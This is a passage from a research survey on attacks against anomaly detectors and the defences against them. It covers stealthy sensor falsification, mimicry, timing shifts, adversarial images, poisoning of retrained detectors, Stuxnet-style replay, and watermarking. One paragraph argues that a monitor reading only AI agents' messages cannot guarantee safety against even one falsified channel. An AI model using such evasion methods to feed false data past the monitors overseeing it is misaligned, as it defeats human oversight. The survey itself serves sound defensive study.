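In the simulated grid, false commands were also harder to hide than false readings. An attacker who falsifies a sensor knows exactly what the detector will receive, but one who takes over a generator's controls can't be sure what the uncompromised sensors will measure, because the grid's frequency also depends on electricity demand. Even when the simulated attacker could foresee demand perfectly, a controller that corrected accumulated errors eventually brought the frequency back to normal. The frequency could still deviate sharply for a short time, which may be enough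 to damage equipment. This kind of control gave no lasting protection against false sensor readings.

### Residuals that look exactly like honest ones

Running sums work because the attacker pushes every residual in the same direction. An attacker can evade them by sending readings whose residuals are random and have the same distribution as honest ones. Every test that uses only the residuals then raises alarms no more often than it does in normal operation. But the readings no longer contain any information about the plant, so the estimate drifts away from the plant's true state.

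The tank's Kalman filter, whose honest residuals have a standard deviation of 2 cm, adds half of each fake residual to its estimate, which raises the variance of its error by 1 cm². Unmetered disturbances add another 1 cm² before the next reading. After 60 fake readings, the error has a standard deviation of about 11 cm, compared with the usual 1.4 cm. The standard deviation would have been about 8 cm if the sensor had sent nothing. The attack does much less damage than a steady push of 3 cm per reading, and the attacker can't choose the direction of the error, but no threshold on the residuals will detect it.

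In *Remote State Estimation under Stochastic Stealthy Attacks*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) study attackers who get only some of their false readings through. They measure stealth by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between false and honest residuals, and look for the attack that causes the largest estimation error within a given limit on that divergence.

In the long run, the share of readings the attacker replaces matters more than how cleverly the replacements are designed. Suppose a plant has one state variable and an uncorrected deviation grows by a factor A at each step. If the attacker replaces more than 1/A² of the readings, the expected error grows without limit. For A = 1.2, that threshold is 69%. It is the same for the optimal attack and for a crude one that sends random residuals, although the optimal attack does more damage at each step. The crude attack also requires less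 knowledge, since the attacker needs only the forecast reading and the covariance of honest residuals.

If the attacks stop, the estimation error returns to its normal level by itself, however well the attacks were designed, but any physical damage, such as an overflowed tank, remains. The proofs assume a linear plant and a filter that nobody corrects during the attack. The practical recommendation is to protect the channel that carries the readings, since a stricter detector can't stop the error from growing if enough false readings get through.

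### Imitating normal behaviour with limited access

Attackers often know less than these calculations assume, or control only part of the data. Experiments in several fields have measured how much these limits weaken their attacks.

Some of the earliest work concerned monitors that record a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, such as a request to open a file. The monitor learns which sequences of calls are normal and flags others. If it has learned every run of three calls that a web server usually makes, an intruder can insert harmless calls into an attack until every run of three matches one the monitor has learned.

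In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002), Wagner and Soto called this a mimicry attack and used it to defeat a published detector. Later monitors also checked where in the program each call came from and which functions were active. Researchers generally agreed that these checks made mimicry harder, but not on how much harder. *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis* (2005) describes a way to evade the additional checks, which leaves the intruder with the same task as before.

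In an industrial plant, the attacker also has to make the false readings agree with those from sensors they don't control. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026), in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, summarise two studies of this problem. In one, Zizzo and colleagues attacked an LSTM forecaster on SWaT and could hide real attacks by falsifying an average of 2.87 of the 12 sensors it monitored. They had full access to the forecaster, so they could calculate how each change would affect its errors.

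Erba and colleagues attacked detectors that reconstruct the readings. Replaying old readings, the simplest way to hide an attack, worked poorly when the attacker controlled less than 95% of the monitored features, presumably because the old readings no longer matched the live ones. False readings that followed relationships between sensors, which the attacker learned from the plant's data, worked better. These attacks worked on several types of neural network without access to the detector, and were fast enough to run live on an industrial testbed.

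Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) measured in *Baiting AI* how much attackers gain from knowing about the detector. They used reinforcement learning to train attacking programs to disturb the timing of a liquid-mixing process, gradually wearing out its equipment and spoiling the product. The attackers faced five kinds of neural detector. Those who knew nothing about the detector reduced its recall by 17% to 28%, those with partial knowledge by 29% to 69%, and those with full knowledge by up to 99.95%. Keeping the detector secret therefore helped a good deal, but did not stop attackers from evading it more often. The study did not include detectors based on physical rules.

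### Changing only when messages arrive

An attacker may be able to mislead a network monitor by delaying messages, without falsifying any values. Many monitors divide traffic into short windows and calculate features for each one, such as the number of messages and the average gap between them. Suppose the windows last two seconds and a burst of ten messages is due just before the end of one. If the attacker delays five of them by a fifth of a second, the monitor counts five in each of two windows instead of ten in one.

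Ennaji and colleagues built an attack on this principle. It shifts the attacker's own messages across window boundaries without changing their contents, and limits each shift to the natural variation in the timing of that traffic. The attacker sends no test messages to the monitor and doesn't need a model of normal traffic. The researchers tested 14 types of malicious traffic from two datasets on three classifiers. The table gives the share of previously detected attack windows that escaped when messages could move by up to one second:

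| Malicious traffic (dataset) | Random forest | Neural network | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed denial of service (DataSense) | 87% | 96% | 85% |
| Denial of service (DataSense) | 79% | 91% | 81% |
| Backdoor access (ToN-IoT) | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| Ransomware (ToN-IoT) | 6% | 41% | 6% |
| Denial of service (ToN-IoT) | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.0% |

The differences arise because the attack works on slow connections that span several windows and have messages close to the window boundaries. Some successes are less impressive than they look, because moving the only messages in a window leaves the monitor nothing to classify. The three classifiers learned from labelled attacks, so they are not strictly expectation models, although many expectation models divide their data into windows in the same way.

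Larger shifts made the attack more effective but easier to notice. On the backdoor traffic, a check for clock drift missed 92% of the attacked traffic when shifts were limited to a tenth of a second, but only 34% when they could be a full second. A rival attack that tested changes on the monitor evaded detection more often, but it needed thousands of attempts for most types of traffic and 328,870 for one type. Anyone logging the monitor's inputs would probably notice that many attempts. An attacker who sends no test messages therefore succeeds somewhat less often but avoids an obvious way of getting caught.

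### Detectors of altered images

An attacker has more freedom with images than with plant readings, because pixels don't have to obey a mass balance. Early detectors relied on the idea that adversarial images must differ statistically from ordinary ones. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples differ by definition, because the classifier would label them correctly if they had the same distribution as the training data.

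A statistical test could reliably recognise groups of about 50 adversarial examples. To catch single ones, researchers gave the classifier an additional output for adversarial inputs and trained it on examples of them. This detected more than 80% of adversarial inputs on two of three datasets. On the third it often failed, but attackers had to make changes two and a half times as large. Inputs that attackers prepared on a different model were easier to detect than those prepared with access to the target model.

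The argument shows that a difference exists, but not that a particular test will find it. Researchers measured statistical differences produced by the attacks that existed at the time, and an attacker can look for other inputs that the classifier gets wrong. In a footnote, Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that optimisation-based attacks defeat their method, though these take more computing.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers in this way. Several failed even against an attacker who didn't know they were there, much as the attack on LeWorldModel often escaped detection without taking the surprise score into account. For each of the others, the researchers wrote a new objective that rewards an image for being close to the original, getting the wrong label and being classified as normal by that detector. A standard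 search then finds an image that does well on all three. They defeated all ten detectors, with and without full access to the models.

Fooling both the classifier and the detector is easier than it may seem, because even a small photograph gives the attacker thousands of numbers to adjust and there are only two models to fool. Carlini and Wagner conclude that the properties thought to reveal adversarial examples are not inherent in them. A detector's success against existing attacks is therefore weak evidence that it works, and a useful test has to include an attack written for that detector.

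### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Flagging an altered image is closely related to labelling it correctly, although flagging sounds easier because the detector doesn't have to work out what the original was. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector robust to changes of up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of up to ε/2.

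A robust detector here is a system that accepts an original image and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε of it. Suppose someone has changed an image by at most ε/2. The new classifier searches the images within ε/2 of the altered one until it finds one that the detector accepts, then returns the detector's label for that image. The search will succeed because the original is within that distance and the detector accepts it. Any other image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector's label for it must also be correct.

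The search would take too long to be practical, but the proof gives a quick way to check claims about detectors. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any researchers had built. Weak attacks in the tests are a more likely explanation than 12 unnoticed breakthroughs in robustness.

The proof doesn't rule out good detectors. Because the classifier it constructs is so slow, a fast robust detector could exist even if a fast robust classifier doesn't. The proof also allows for a detector that stops only some attacks or makes them harder to carry out. If the detector uses additional data that the attacker can't alter, the resulting classifier needs those data too, so its robustness would be less surprising.

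### Readings that fit two different situations

An altered stop sign still looks like a stop sign to a person, so the image still contains evidence of what it is, even if a detector misses it. Sometimes the data contain no evidence of which reading is true. Suppose the tank has four level sensors and an attacker may control any two of them. Two sensors report 2.5 m, which is safe, and two report 3.5 m, which isn't. Either pair could be false. If both pairs' past readings are also plausible, no monitor can determine which level is real, however much training data or computing power it has.

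A fifth sensor would let the monitor identify the true value, because at least three of the five would be unaltered and would agree. More generally, if an attacker can falsify q channels, the monitor must be able to work out the state after losing any 2q of them. The false readings in the power grid are an extreme case, in which the attacker changes every reading that could have revealed the true state.

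In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) proves a version of this for mobile phone networks. A learned program balances the load between cells, and a monitor hands control to a simpler, verified program if the load gets too close to an unsafe level. Many of the readings come from phones, some of which may belong to attackers. If the monitor may intervene only when the network has really left its normal range, it can guarantee safety against q false channels only if the network's state can still be worked out after removing any 2q channels. This condition is also sufficient when the readings have no noise and the switch is immediate.

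The proof assumes that the attacker can steer the network into the state that the false readings conceal. This was impossible in 5 of the 14 configurations that Al-Eryani examined, mainly because the network had too few controls. When it is possible, every monitor must either treat the harmless explanation as correct and risk missing a real danger, or intervene and sometimes interrupt a network that was working properly.

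In a simulation with six cells and eight channels, two of them false, a monitor that accepted the attacker's preferred explanation never intervened, and the load deviation reached 53 times the safe limit. A better monitor tracked all the states that fitted the readings and intervened if any of them was too close to the limit. The deviation then never exceeded 58% of the safe limit. This monitor can't miss a danger as long as the true state is among those it considers, which is certain only if the readings have no noise. The attacker can still make it intervene at will, so the network stays safe but may run on the simpler program much of the time.

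The monitor can also tolerate more false channels if it has less to determine. For example, if safety depends on only some cells, it doesn't need the load in the others. In the same network, the monitor could guarantee safety for every cell with one false channel, for a single important cell with two, and for the total load with three. The gain depends on the exact condition, and there was none for three alternating cells.

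Readings that the attacker can't influence help most. Once the network had three counters inside its base stations that phones couldn't falsify, the monitor could work out the state from these alone, even if all six other channels were false. A monitor that reads only the messages of the AI agents it supervises has no such readings, so Al-Eryani concludes that it can't guarantee safety if even one channel is false.

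## Attackers who change what the defender expects

An attacker who faces a fixed expectation model has to keep false data within the model's tolerance to avoid detection. But few expectation models can stay fixed for long, because the systems they monitor change. The attention network of Koistinen and colleagues, for example, raised far too many false alarms on untampered SWaT data recorded two years after its training data. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent data, but an attacker may have supplied some of those data, and retraining can then teach the model to expect the attacker's changes as well as the genuine ones.

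### How accepted readings move an average

The simplest expectation model that updates itself is a running average. After each reading it accepts, the average moves a fraction α of the way towards that reading:

new average = old average + α × (reading − old average)

Suppose a monitor expects the pressure in a pipe to be 200 kPa, rejects readings more than 5 kPa from the average, and uses α = 0.1. An attacker who always reports 5 kPa more than the current average raises it by 0.5 kPa each time. After ten accepted readings the average is 205 kPa, so the monitor accepts a reading of 210 kPa, twice as far from 200 kPa as it originally allowed. If r is the largest deviation the monitor accepts, k readings can shift the average by k × α × r.

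The attacker has to keep raising the false reading. Reporting 205 kPa ten times would shift the average by only 3.3 kPa, and no number of repetitions would take it past 205. (ConfGuard's reference moved in a similar way when false estimates entered its history.)

Accurate readings in the same stream pull the average back. If one reading in ten is false and the other nine are 200 kPa, the average stays around 200.6 kPa however long the attack lasts, because at that level the false readings raise it as much as the accurate ones lower it.

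### How far an attacker can drag the centre of normal data

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) work out such limits for a detector that averages many features at once. The detector treats each input as a point, calculates the centre of the training points, and flags any new point farther than a radius r from that centre. The operators set r by hand, so an attacker can move only the centre. Kloft and Laskov measure how far the centre moves toward the input that the attacker eventually wants the detector to accept, and express this displacement, D, in radii.

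If the attacker supplies all the new data, the outcome depends on how much the detector remembers. Suppose it starts with n honest points and then accepts i points from the attacker. If it averages everything it has ever accepted, each new point counts for less than the one before, and D is at most ln(1 + i/n). If every new point has a fixed weight of 1/n, as in the running average, D can reach i/n. The table shows how many points the attacker needs when n is 1,000:

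| Displacement of the centre | Detector that remembers everything | Detector with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | About 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | About 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | About 147,400 | 5,000 |

Unlimited memory gives much better protection but also makes the detector respond very slowly to legitimate changes in the data. Once it has processed 100,000 points, a new one has almost no effect. Kloft and Laskov therefore consider this option of little practical use.

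A detector with limited memory can also store a fixed number of points and discard one whenever a new one arrives. If it discards the stored point nearest to the new one, an attacker who sends many similar points mostly replaces their own. In simulations, the displacement still grew in proportion to the number of attack points, and it grew faster when the data had more dimensions. Kloft and Laskov also tested the attack on a detector trained on 250 real requests to a web server. To get each of 20 known exploits accepted, the attacker needed poisoned requests numbering only 2% to 35% of the training set.

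The attacker does much worse when honest data keep arriving. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the new points and the detector accepts all the honest ones, the expected displacement cannot exceed ν/(1 − ν) radii. The pipe example reached this limit, with ν at 0.1 and the average moving by one ninth of 5 kPa. A share of 5% gives a limit of 0.05 radii, 20% gives 0.25 and 50% gives 1.

In the web traffic, the 20 exploits lay between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside the detector's boundary, so the formula predicts that an attacker must send between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. Simulations of the nearest and farthest exploits agreed well with this. For the farthest, the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%, and for the nearest, it failed with 4.5% and succeeded with 6%. Sending that much traffic to a busy website is expensive.

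The limit is much less reassuring for an industrial plant. An attacker who controls the only pressure sensor on a pipe supplies all of its readings, so ν is 1 and there is no limit. The formula also assumes that the centre of the honest data doesn't move, but the detector only needs updating if it does.

### Teaching a network monitor to expect a flood

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studies a monitor for Abilene, a large American research network. The monitor records the traffic volume on 54 links every five minutes. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the four patterns that account for most of the variation, such as a group of links that get busier together. The surprise score measures how much of the traffic these patterns can't explain. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with traffic,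 normally produces a high score because it adds a lot of unexplained traffic to the links it crosses.

PCA chooses patterns by their variance, so an attacker can influence the choice by making traffic vary more. During the training week, the attacker sends bursts of extra traffic along the route they plan to flood. If the bursts are large enough, one of the four patterns tilts towards that route, so the later flood leaves a smaller residual.

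Before any poisoning, the monitor missed 4% of floods. Adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the links along the route doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. The attackers sent most of their extra traffic when the first link was already busy, which worked better than sending it at random. Using more than four patterns didn't protect the monitor.

Gradual poisoning worked even better. The operators retrain the monitor every week on the previous week's data, after removing anything it flagged. An attacker who increased the volume by 5% each week had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) compared weekly growth rates from 1% to 15%. The slower schedules took many weeks to reach the same result but were harder to notice.

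*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) replaces variance with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their own median. A few extreme values can't change this measure much. Suppose seven readings lie 0, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 units from their median. The median distance is 3 and the average squared distance is about 10. If an attacker moves the farthest reading to 50 units away, the median distance is still 3, but the average squared distance rises to about 363.

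Their detector, also called ANTIDOTE, looks for the patterns with the largest spread by this measure. It also sets its alarm threshold using a Laplace distribution, in which large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Nelson found that the original formula, which assumes normally distributed errors, would have flagged too much honest traffic when combined with the robust patterns.

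On clean data, ANTIDOTE and the original monitor performed about equally well. When the attacker added 10% to the traffic, ANTIDOTE's performance fell only slightly, while the original monitor's fell sharply. With moderate amounts of poison, the original monitor began to approach random guessing. ANTIDOTE protected nearly all of the 144 routes through the network. However, the researchers designed the poison to increase variance, which ANTIDOTE doesn't use, so these results are weaker evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who designs the poison for ANTIDOTE.

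### Poisoning detectors in industrial plants

An attacker who controls one sensor may find it hard to do serious damage while staying within a neural detector's tolerance. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) therefore asked whether such an attacker could change the tolerance first. Their detector was an autoencoder that rebuilt short sequences of readings. The operators retrained it regularly on new data that had raised no alarm. The attacker knew the detector completely, and the plant's controller received the same false readings as the detector.

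The attacker needs poisoned data that moves the model towards accepting one planned attack. Every poisoned sequence has to pass the current model, and the poisoning must not cause honest data to raise alarms. Kravchik and colleagues tried two ways to find such data. One starts from an honest signal and moves towards the planned attack in the largest steps the detector accepts. The other calculates how each change to the training data would alter the retrained model, and moves in smaller steps.

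They simulated seven of the SWaT attacks, all of which falsify a tank's level so that it overflows or runs dry. When the autoencoder rebuilt sequences of two readings, the first method worked for all seven attacks and needed between 1 and 11 poisoned samples, each a stretch of false data. With sequences of 30 readings, it worked for six attacks and needed between 5 and 39 samples. Longer sequences are harder to poison because each false reading has to be consistent with more of its neighbours. Longer sequences also made ordinary detection slightly worse, reducing F1 from 0.85 with single readings to 0.83.

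Lowering the alarm threshold made poisoning harder too, because each step had to be smaller. At half the usual threshold, one poisoning method failed completely on an attack that abruptly reports a low tank level. On the SWaT recordings, the threshold could drop to a quarter of its usual value without causing false alarms, but those recordings cover only 11 days. Over a longer period, a low threshold would reject more honest changes.

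Running two detectors together gave the largest improvement. On artificial signals, a detector that rebuilt sequences of 2 readings accepted a large attack after 8 poisoned samples, and one that rebuilt sequences of 22 accepted it after 5. When either could raise the alarm, the attacker needed 62 samples, about six times as much data as the original training set. Poisoning on that scale takes a long time, during which a human operator may notice it or normal drift in the signals may undo it.

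The SWaT tests used recorded data, so the plant could not react to the poison. In a working plant, a controller that receives a slightly low level reading will let in more water, which changes other readings. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) added a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant to study such reactions. Poisoning was harder there because the plant's response can expose the false data or weaken their effect. The attacker needed two additional neural networks to predict how the process would behave.

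### When malicious data are identical to honest data

Retraining can fail even if every training example has the correct label. Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues (2013) introduced the idea of data nullification in *Approaches to adversarial drift*. In data nullification, attackers learn so much about honest data that they can imitate it perfectly. Sethi and Kantardzic explain that the malicious and honest examples then overlap, so no classifier can separate them using the existing features.

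Suppose a spam filter uses only a message's length, wording and time of sending, and spammers learn to match honest messages on all three. If a tenth of the messages are spam, the filter can do no better than accepting everything, which is right 90% of the time. More labelled examples wouldn't help, because some messages with the same features would be labelled spam and others honest. An expectation model has the same problem, since it gives the same surprise score to inputs with the same features.

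The defender then has to find new features, such as the sender's history, which requires people to examine individual messages. Predict-Detect hides the purpose of half its features to avoid this, even though hiding it makes the first attack slightly easier.

### Genuine signals with signs of forgery

Data nullification makes false data look genuine, but an attacker who controls the source of the genuine data can also make those data look false. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, point out that detecting computer-generated fakes requires real examples for comparison. They expect armed forces to deny each other such examples, for instance by adding the typical flaws of generated data to their own genuine radio traffic.

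Suppose a faint repeating pattern appears in 90% of forged transmissions and 1% of genuine ones. The pattern is strong evidence of forgery, because it is 90 times as common in forgeries. If the sender adds it to half of their genuine transmissions, it appears in about 50% of them and is only 1.8 times as common in forgeries. A detector trained on the new transmissions will correctly learn to treat the pattern as weak evidence.

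Collecting more recent data doesn't help, because the sender contaminates that too. Examples from before the contamination began might help if the sender's equipment and habits haven't changed since. Geist and Blumenthal offer arguments for their prediction but no experiment. The method also works only for someone who produces most of the genuine data the defender sees, as an army does with its own radio traffic. A thief trying to deceive a bank couldn't use it, because he can't add flaws to the other customers' transactions.

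### What protection costs when honest conditions change

Slow poisoning and slow honest drift can produce exactly the same readings, so any defence that resists one will tend to resist the other. In the pipe monitor, lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces how far an attacker can shift the average in ten readings from 5 kPa to 0.5 kPa, but it also slows the response to real changes. If a new pump raises the pressure by 4 kPa, the average covers 65% of the change in ten readings with α = 0.1 and about 10% with α = 0.01. If the pump raises it by 8 kPa, the monitor rejects every new reading at either setting, so the average doesn't move and the alarms continue until someone resets the monitor.

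Robust statistics limit an attacker's influence, but they can be slow to reflect genuine changes. Suppose the monitor uses the median of the last 30 daily readings and an attacker falsifies a fifth of them. If honest readings are normally distributed, the attacker can shift the median by only about 0.3 standard deviations, however extreme the false values are. A running average that accepts deviations of up to 3 standard deviations could move by 0.75. But the median also gives little weight to new honest readings while they are a minority. After a large, genuine overnight change, it would barely move for two weeks and then jump most of the way to the new level within a day or two.

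A detector can also stop learning when there are signs of an attack. In one version of the centroid detector, Kloft and Laskov monitor the share of honest inputs it rejects, which rises when an attacker drags the centre away from honest data. If the rate exceeds a limit, the detector stops updating or returns to an earlier state. In their tests, a limit of 0.5% didn't interrupt normal operation. A much lower limit would stop updates almost permanently, and a much higher one could let an attack through. Honest drift also increases rejections, so this safeguard can stop updates when they are most needed.

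Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data for a period such as 24 hours, to estimate the rejection rate reliably before the detector learns from the data. The delay also gives operators time to discover an attack and discard its data. With a 24-hour delay, however, the model is always at least a day out of date. A day is also far too short to expose the network attack that took three weeks, because each day's data looked almost normal.

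Comparing the current model with one from a trusted period can reveal slow changes. The poisoned pipe average moved by only 0.5 kPa at a time, but after ten readings it was 5 kPa from the original value. An operator could set a limit of 3 kPa on the total change and investigate anything larger. Legitimate drift will eventually reach that limit too, and the operator will then need a new reference from a period known to be clean. If the new reference comes from poisoned data, the attacker's shift becomes permanent. Inspections helped ConfGuard only when they were frequent.

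The defender can also test new training data before using it. Nelson did this for SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from labelled messages. The test trains the filter with and without each new message, and rejects the message if it makes the filter noticeably worse at classifying a set of known messages. The test removed every message from an attack that filled the training data with thousands of ordinary words to make honest mail look like spam. It caught at most a quarter of the messages in an attack aimed at one future email, because those messages had little effect on how the filter classified other mail. The test also rejected about 3% of harmless training messages, and the share of honest mail the filter classified correctly fell from 98% to 95%. Nelson warns that the test may reject the first examples of a new type of spam because they are unlike anything the filter has seen.

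People can use information that isn't in the data, such as a maintenance record that explains a change in pressure. But their time is limited, and a detector that flags every change will waste much of it on changes that don't matter. A person who checks readings one at a time may also see nothing wrong with any of them, so showing the total change since the last trusted period is more useful.

Attackers can poison a spam filter through the labels people give to messages. In another of Nelson's experiments, the attacker sent messages with the text of honest mail and the header details of a future spam campaign, and the simulated user filed them as honest. When these messages made up 1% of the training set, the share of the campaign's spam that SpamBayes failed to label as spam rose from about 10% to more than 80%. When the user filed them as spam instead, the share of other spam that SpamBayes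 failed to label as spam rose to nearly 15%.

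## Secret signals, hidden checks and independent sensors

To get false data past an expectation model, an attacker has to know which readings the model predicts and be able to supply them. Defenders can make the predicted readings depend on a secret, keep changing the check, or use sensors that the attacker can't reach.

### Replayed readings at Natanz

An attacker can produce plausible readings without understanding the plant by replaying a recording of normal operation. All 11 of Blakely's detectors missed this attack, which is called a replay attack.

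The best-known example is Stuxnet, malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes an early version that recorded 21 seconds of sensor values, then closed valves so that gas pressure built up in the centrifuges. It played the recording in a loop to the plant's own control program until the attack ended. The control-room screens and any alarm software received the same loop.

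A later version of Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges. It suspended the control program, which left the last normal speeds in the controller's memory. It did not replay readings, although many accounts say that it did. Langner worked this out from the code but could not establish how much damage Stuxnet did.

A forecast that uses the control commands exposes a frozen level sensor in the tank, but often not a replay. The controller calculates its commands from the readings, so if it receives old readings, it issues the old commands again, and a forecast based on those commands matches the recording. In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues give conditions under which a monitor eventually raises alarms no more often during a replay than in normal operation. Several common kinds of controller meet these conditions.

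### Adding a secret signal to the commands

In 2009 Mo and Sinopoli proposed adding a small random signal to every command and checking that the readings respond to it. They called this signal a physical watermark. The attacker can't read it, and replayed readings contain the plant's response to an older watermark.

*A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) gives the equation for a plant with one state:

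yₜ₊₁ = a yₜ + b(uₜ + eₜ) + wₜ

Here yₜ is the true output, uₜ is the controller's ordinary command, eₜ is the watermark and wₜ is random disturbance. The monitor knows the watermark and includes it in the forecast, so if zₜ is the reported reading, the residual is

rₜ₊₁ = zₜ₊₁ − a zₜ − b(uₜ + eₜ)

With honest readings, everything cancels except the disturbance wₜ. During a replay, the readings come from a time when the watermark was e′ₜ and the disturbance was w′ₜ. The ordinary commands are the same as they were then, so they cancel, but the watermarks don't:

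rₜ₊₁ = w′ₜ + b(e′ₜ − eₜ)

The residual's variance therefore rises from σ_w² to σ_w² + 2b²σ_e², where σ_w² and σ_e² are the variances of the disturbance and the watermark. The residual also becomes correlated with the current watermark, and *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) proposes testing for this correlation.

Suppose a controller keeps the tank at 2 m and residuals from honest data have a standard deviation of 1 cm. The watermark varies the inflow so that the level moves up or down by a random amount every five minutes, also with a standard deviation of 1 cm. A replay triples the variance of the residuals. A threshold of 3 cm then flags 8% of readings instead of 0.27%, so the first alarm comes after about an hour on average.

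Testing the correlation gives clearer evidence. The monitor multiplies each residual by the watermark that preceded it and adds up 20 of these products. When the readings are genuine, the total averages near zero, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. During a replay, it averages −20.

Encrypting and authenticating the readings would also stop an attacker on the network from replaying them. But Weerakkody and colleagues point out that encryption can't protect a temperature sensor from someone who heats it and puts a metal cover over it. A watermark might reveal this attack, because the covered sensor no longer responds properly to the plant's heater.

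*A Switching Multiplicative Watermarking Scheme for Detection of Stealthy Cyber-Attacks* (Ferrari and Teixeira, 2020) puts the watermark on the readings instead. Secret filters alter each sensor's output before transmission, and matching filters at the controller undo the change. This needn't disturb the plant, but like encryption, it protects a reading only after it leaves the sensor.

### What a watermark costs

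A watermark in the commands disturbs the plant even when no one is attacking it. If the tank's controller corrects each deviation at the next step, the watermark raises the variance of the water level from 1 to 2 cm². A weaker watermark would disturb the level less but take longer to expose a replay.

Weerakkody and colleagues simulated this trade-off on a system of four tanks and two pumps. They scored control performance by combining squared deviations from the target with pump effort, so a higher score meant worse control, and tested watermarks that raised the score by 10% to 100%. Larger watermarks made replays easier to detect. The right balance depends on the plant, since a small variation that is harmless in a water tank could spoil a machined part.

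One way to reduce the cost is to strengthen the watermark only when there are signs of an attack. Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025), in *DynaMark*, used reinforcement learning to train a program that chooses the watermark's variance from the latest readings and the estimated probability of an attack. The table shows how the results depended on what the training rewarded, in tests on a digital emulator of an industrial machine-tool controller:

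| Training goal | Average steps before the first alarm | Alarm rate during the attack | Loss of control performance (DynaMark = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving energy only | 34 | 5% | 0.06 |
| Balance of all goals (DynaMark) | 1 | 69% | 1 |
| Detection only | 0 | 99.8% | 99 |

Detecting an attack immediately instead of after one step made the loss of control performance about a hundred times greater. On a physical stepper motor, the estimated probability of an attack reached 1 within five samples of the start of a replay.

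Making the watermark proportional to the estimated probability of an attack was less reliable. In normal operation that probability is close to zero, so the watermark is too, and a replay may then do little to raise the estimate. Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2022) limit the watermark's effect on control performance by restricting how often the system adds it. In work on the SWaT water treatment plant, *Time Constant* (2024) delays a control action by a random amount and looks for the same delay in the readings.

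Watermarks can also help check camera images, although it is hard to write equations for how an image should change. In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026) train a world model for a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target while avoiding a person's moving arm. The model predicts the next few latent states from the watermarked commands, and a cumulative sum adds up the differences between these predictions and the states the model computes from the camera images. If signs of a replay persist, the robot ignores the camera and stops smoothly, using measurements of its own position and speed that the researchers assume the attacker can't change.

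### Attackers who still pass

A watermark shows that the readings respond to the current commands, but false readings can respond too. An attacker can subtract a slowly growing error from the tank's live readings without changing how they respond to the commands. Weerakkody and colleagues note that watermarks generally fail against such attacks, including the false readings that fit a power grid's equations.

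An attacker who can read the watermarked commands and knows the plant's equations can simulate the correct response, so at least some of the commands have to stay secret, for example through encryption. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems* (Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli, 2014) presents a watermark designed for cases where the attacker knows the equations but can read only some of the commands and readings.

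Attackers who don't know the equations may be able to learn them. Rubio-Hernan, De Cicco and Garcia-Alfaro (2017) tested this in *On the use of watermark-based schemes to detect cyber-physical attacks*, using 200 simulations of a simplified chemical plant. When the attacker only replayed old readings, a watermark with fixed statistics kept the alarm on for a median of more than 90% of the attack. They then simulated an attacker who listened to both commands and readings and estimated how the plant responds. This attacker calculated the response that the current watermark should produce and added it to the old readings, which reduced the median to around 20%.

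Switching between several watermarks with different averages and variances made learning harder for attackers. It caught those who fitted a general-purpose filter to the data, but worked less well against those who estimated the parameters of the plant's equations. For simple plants with one state, *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) derives an upper limit on the probability that an attacker who has to learn the equations will escape detection. In this setting, adding a secret signal can also improve security by making the plant harder to learn.

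### Checks that keep changing

A moving-target defence changes the system itself so that knowledge of its normal equations isn't enough. Weerakkody and colleagues attach an extra device to the plant whose state x̃ₜ follows

x̃ₜ₊₁ = A₁,ₜ x̃ₜ + A₂,ₜ xₜ + Bₜ uₜ + noise

The plant's state xₜ affects the device, but the device does not affect the plant. Secret random numbers determine the matrices, which change at every step. The defender knows the matrices and can predict the device's readings from the plant's reported readings.

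A simpler version shows why this is hard to fake. Suppose a device on two tanks reports p times the level of tank A plus q times the level of tank B. The true levels are 3.0 m and 2.0 m, and at this step p is 0.5 and q is 1.2, so the device reports 3.9. An attacker who wants to report tank A's level as 2.5 m has to lower the device's reading by 0.5p, or 0.25. The attacker can see all the true readings but can work out from them only that 3p + 2q = 3.9, which many pairs of numbers satisfy. If the attacker guesses that p is 1 and lowers the reading by 0.5, the defender gets a residual of −0.25. If p and q stayed fixed, a second set of readings at different levels would reveal both numbers.

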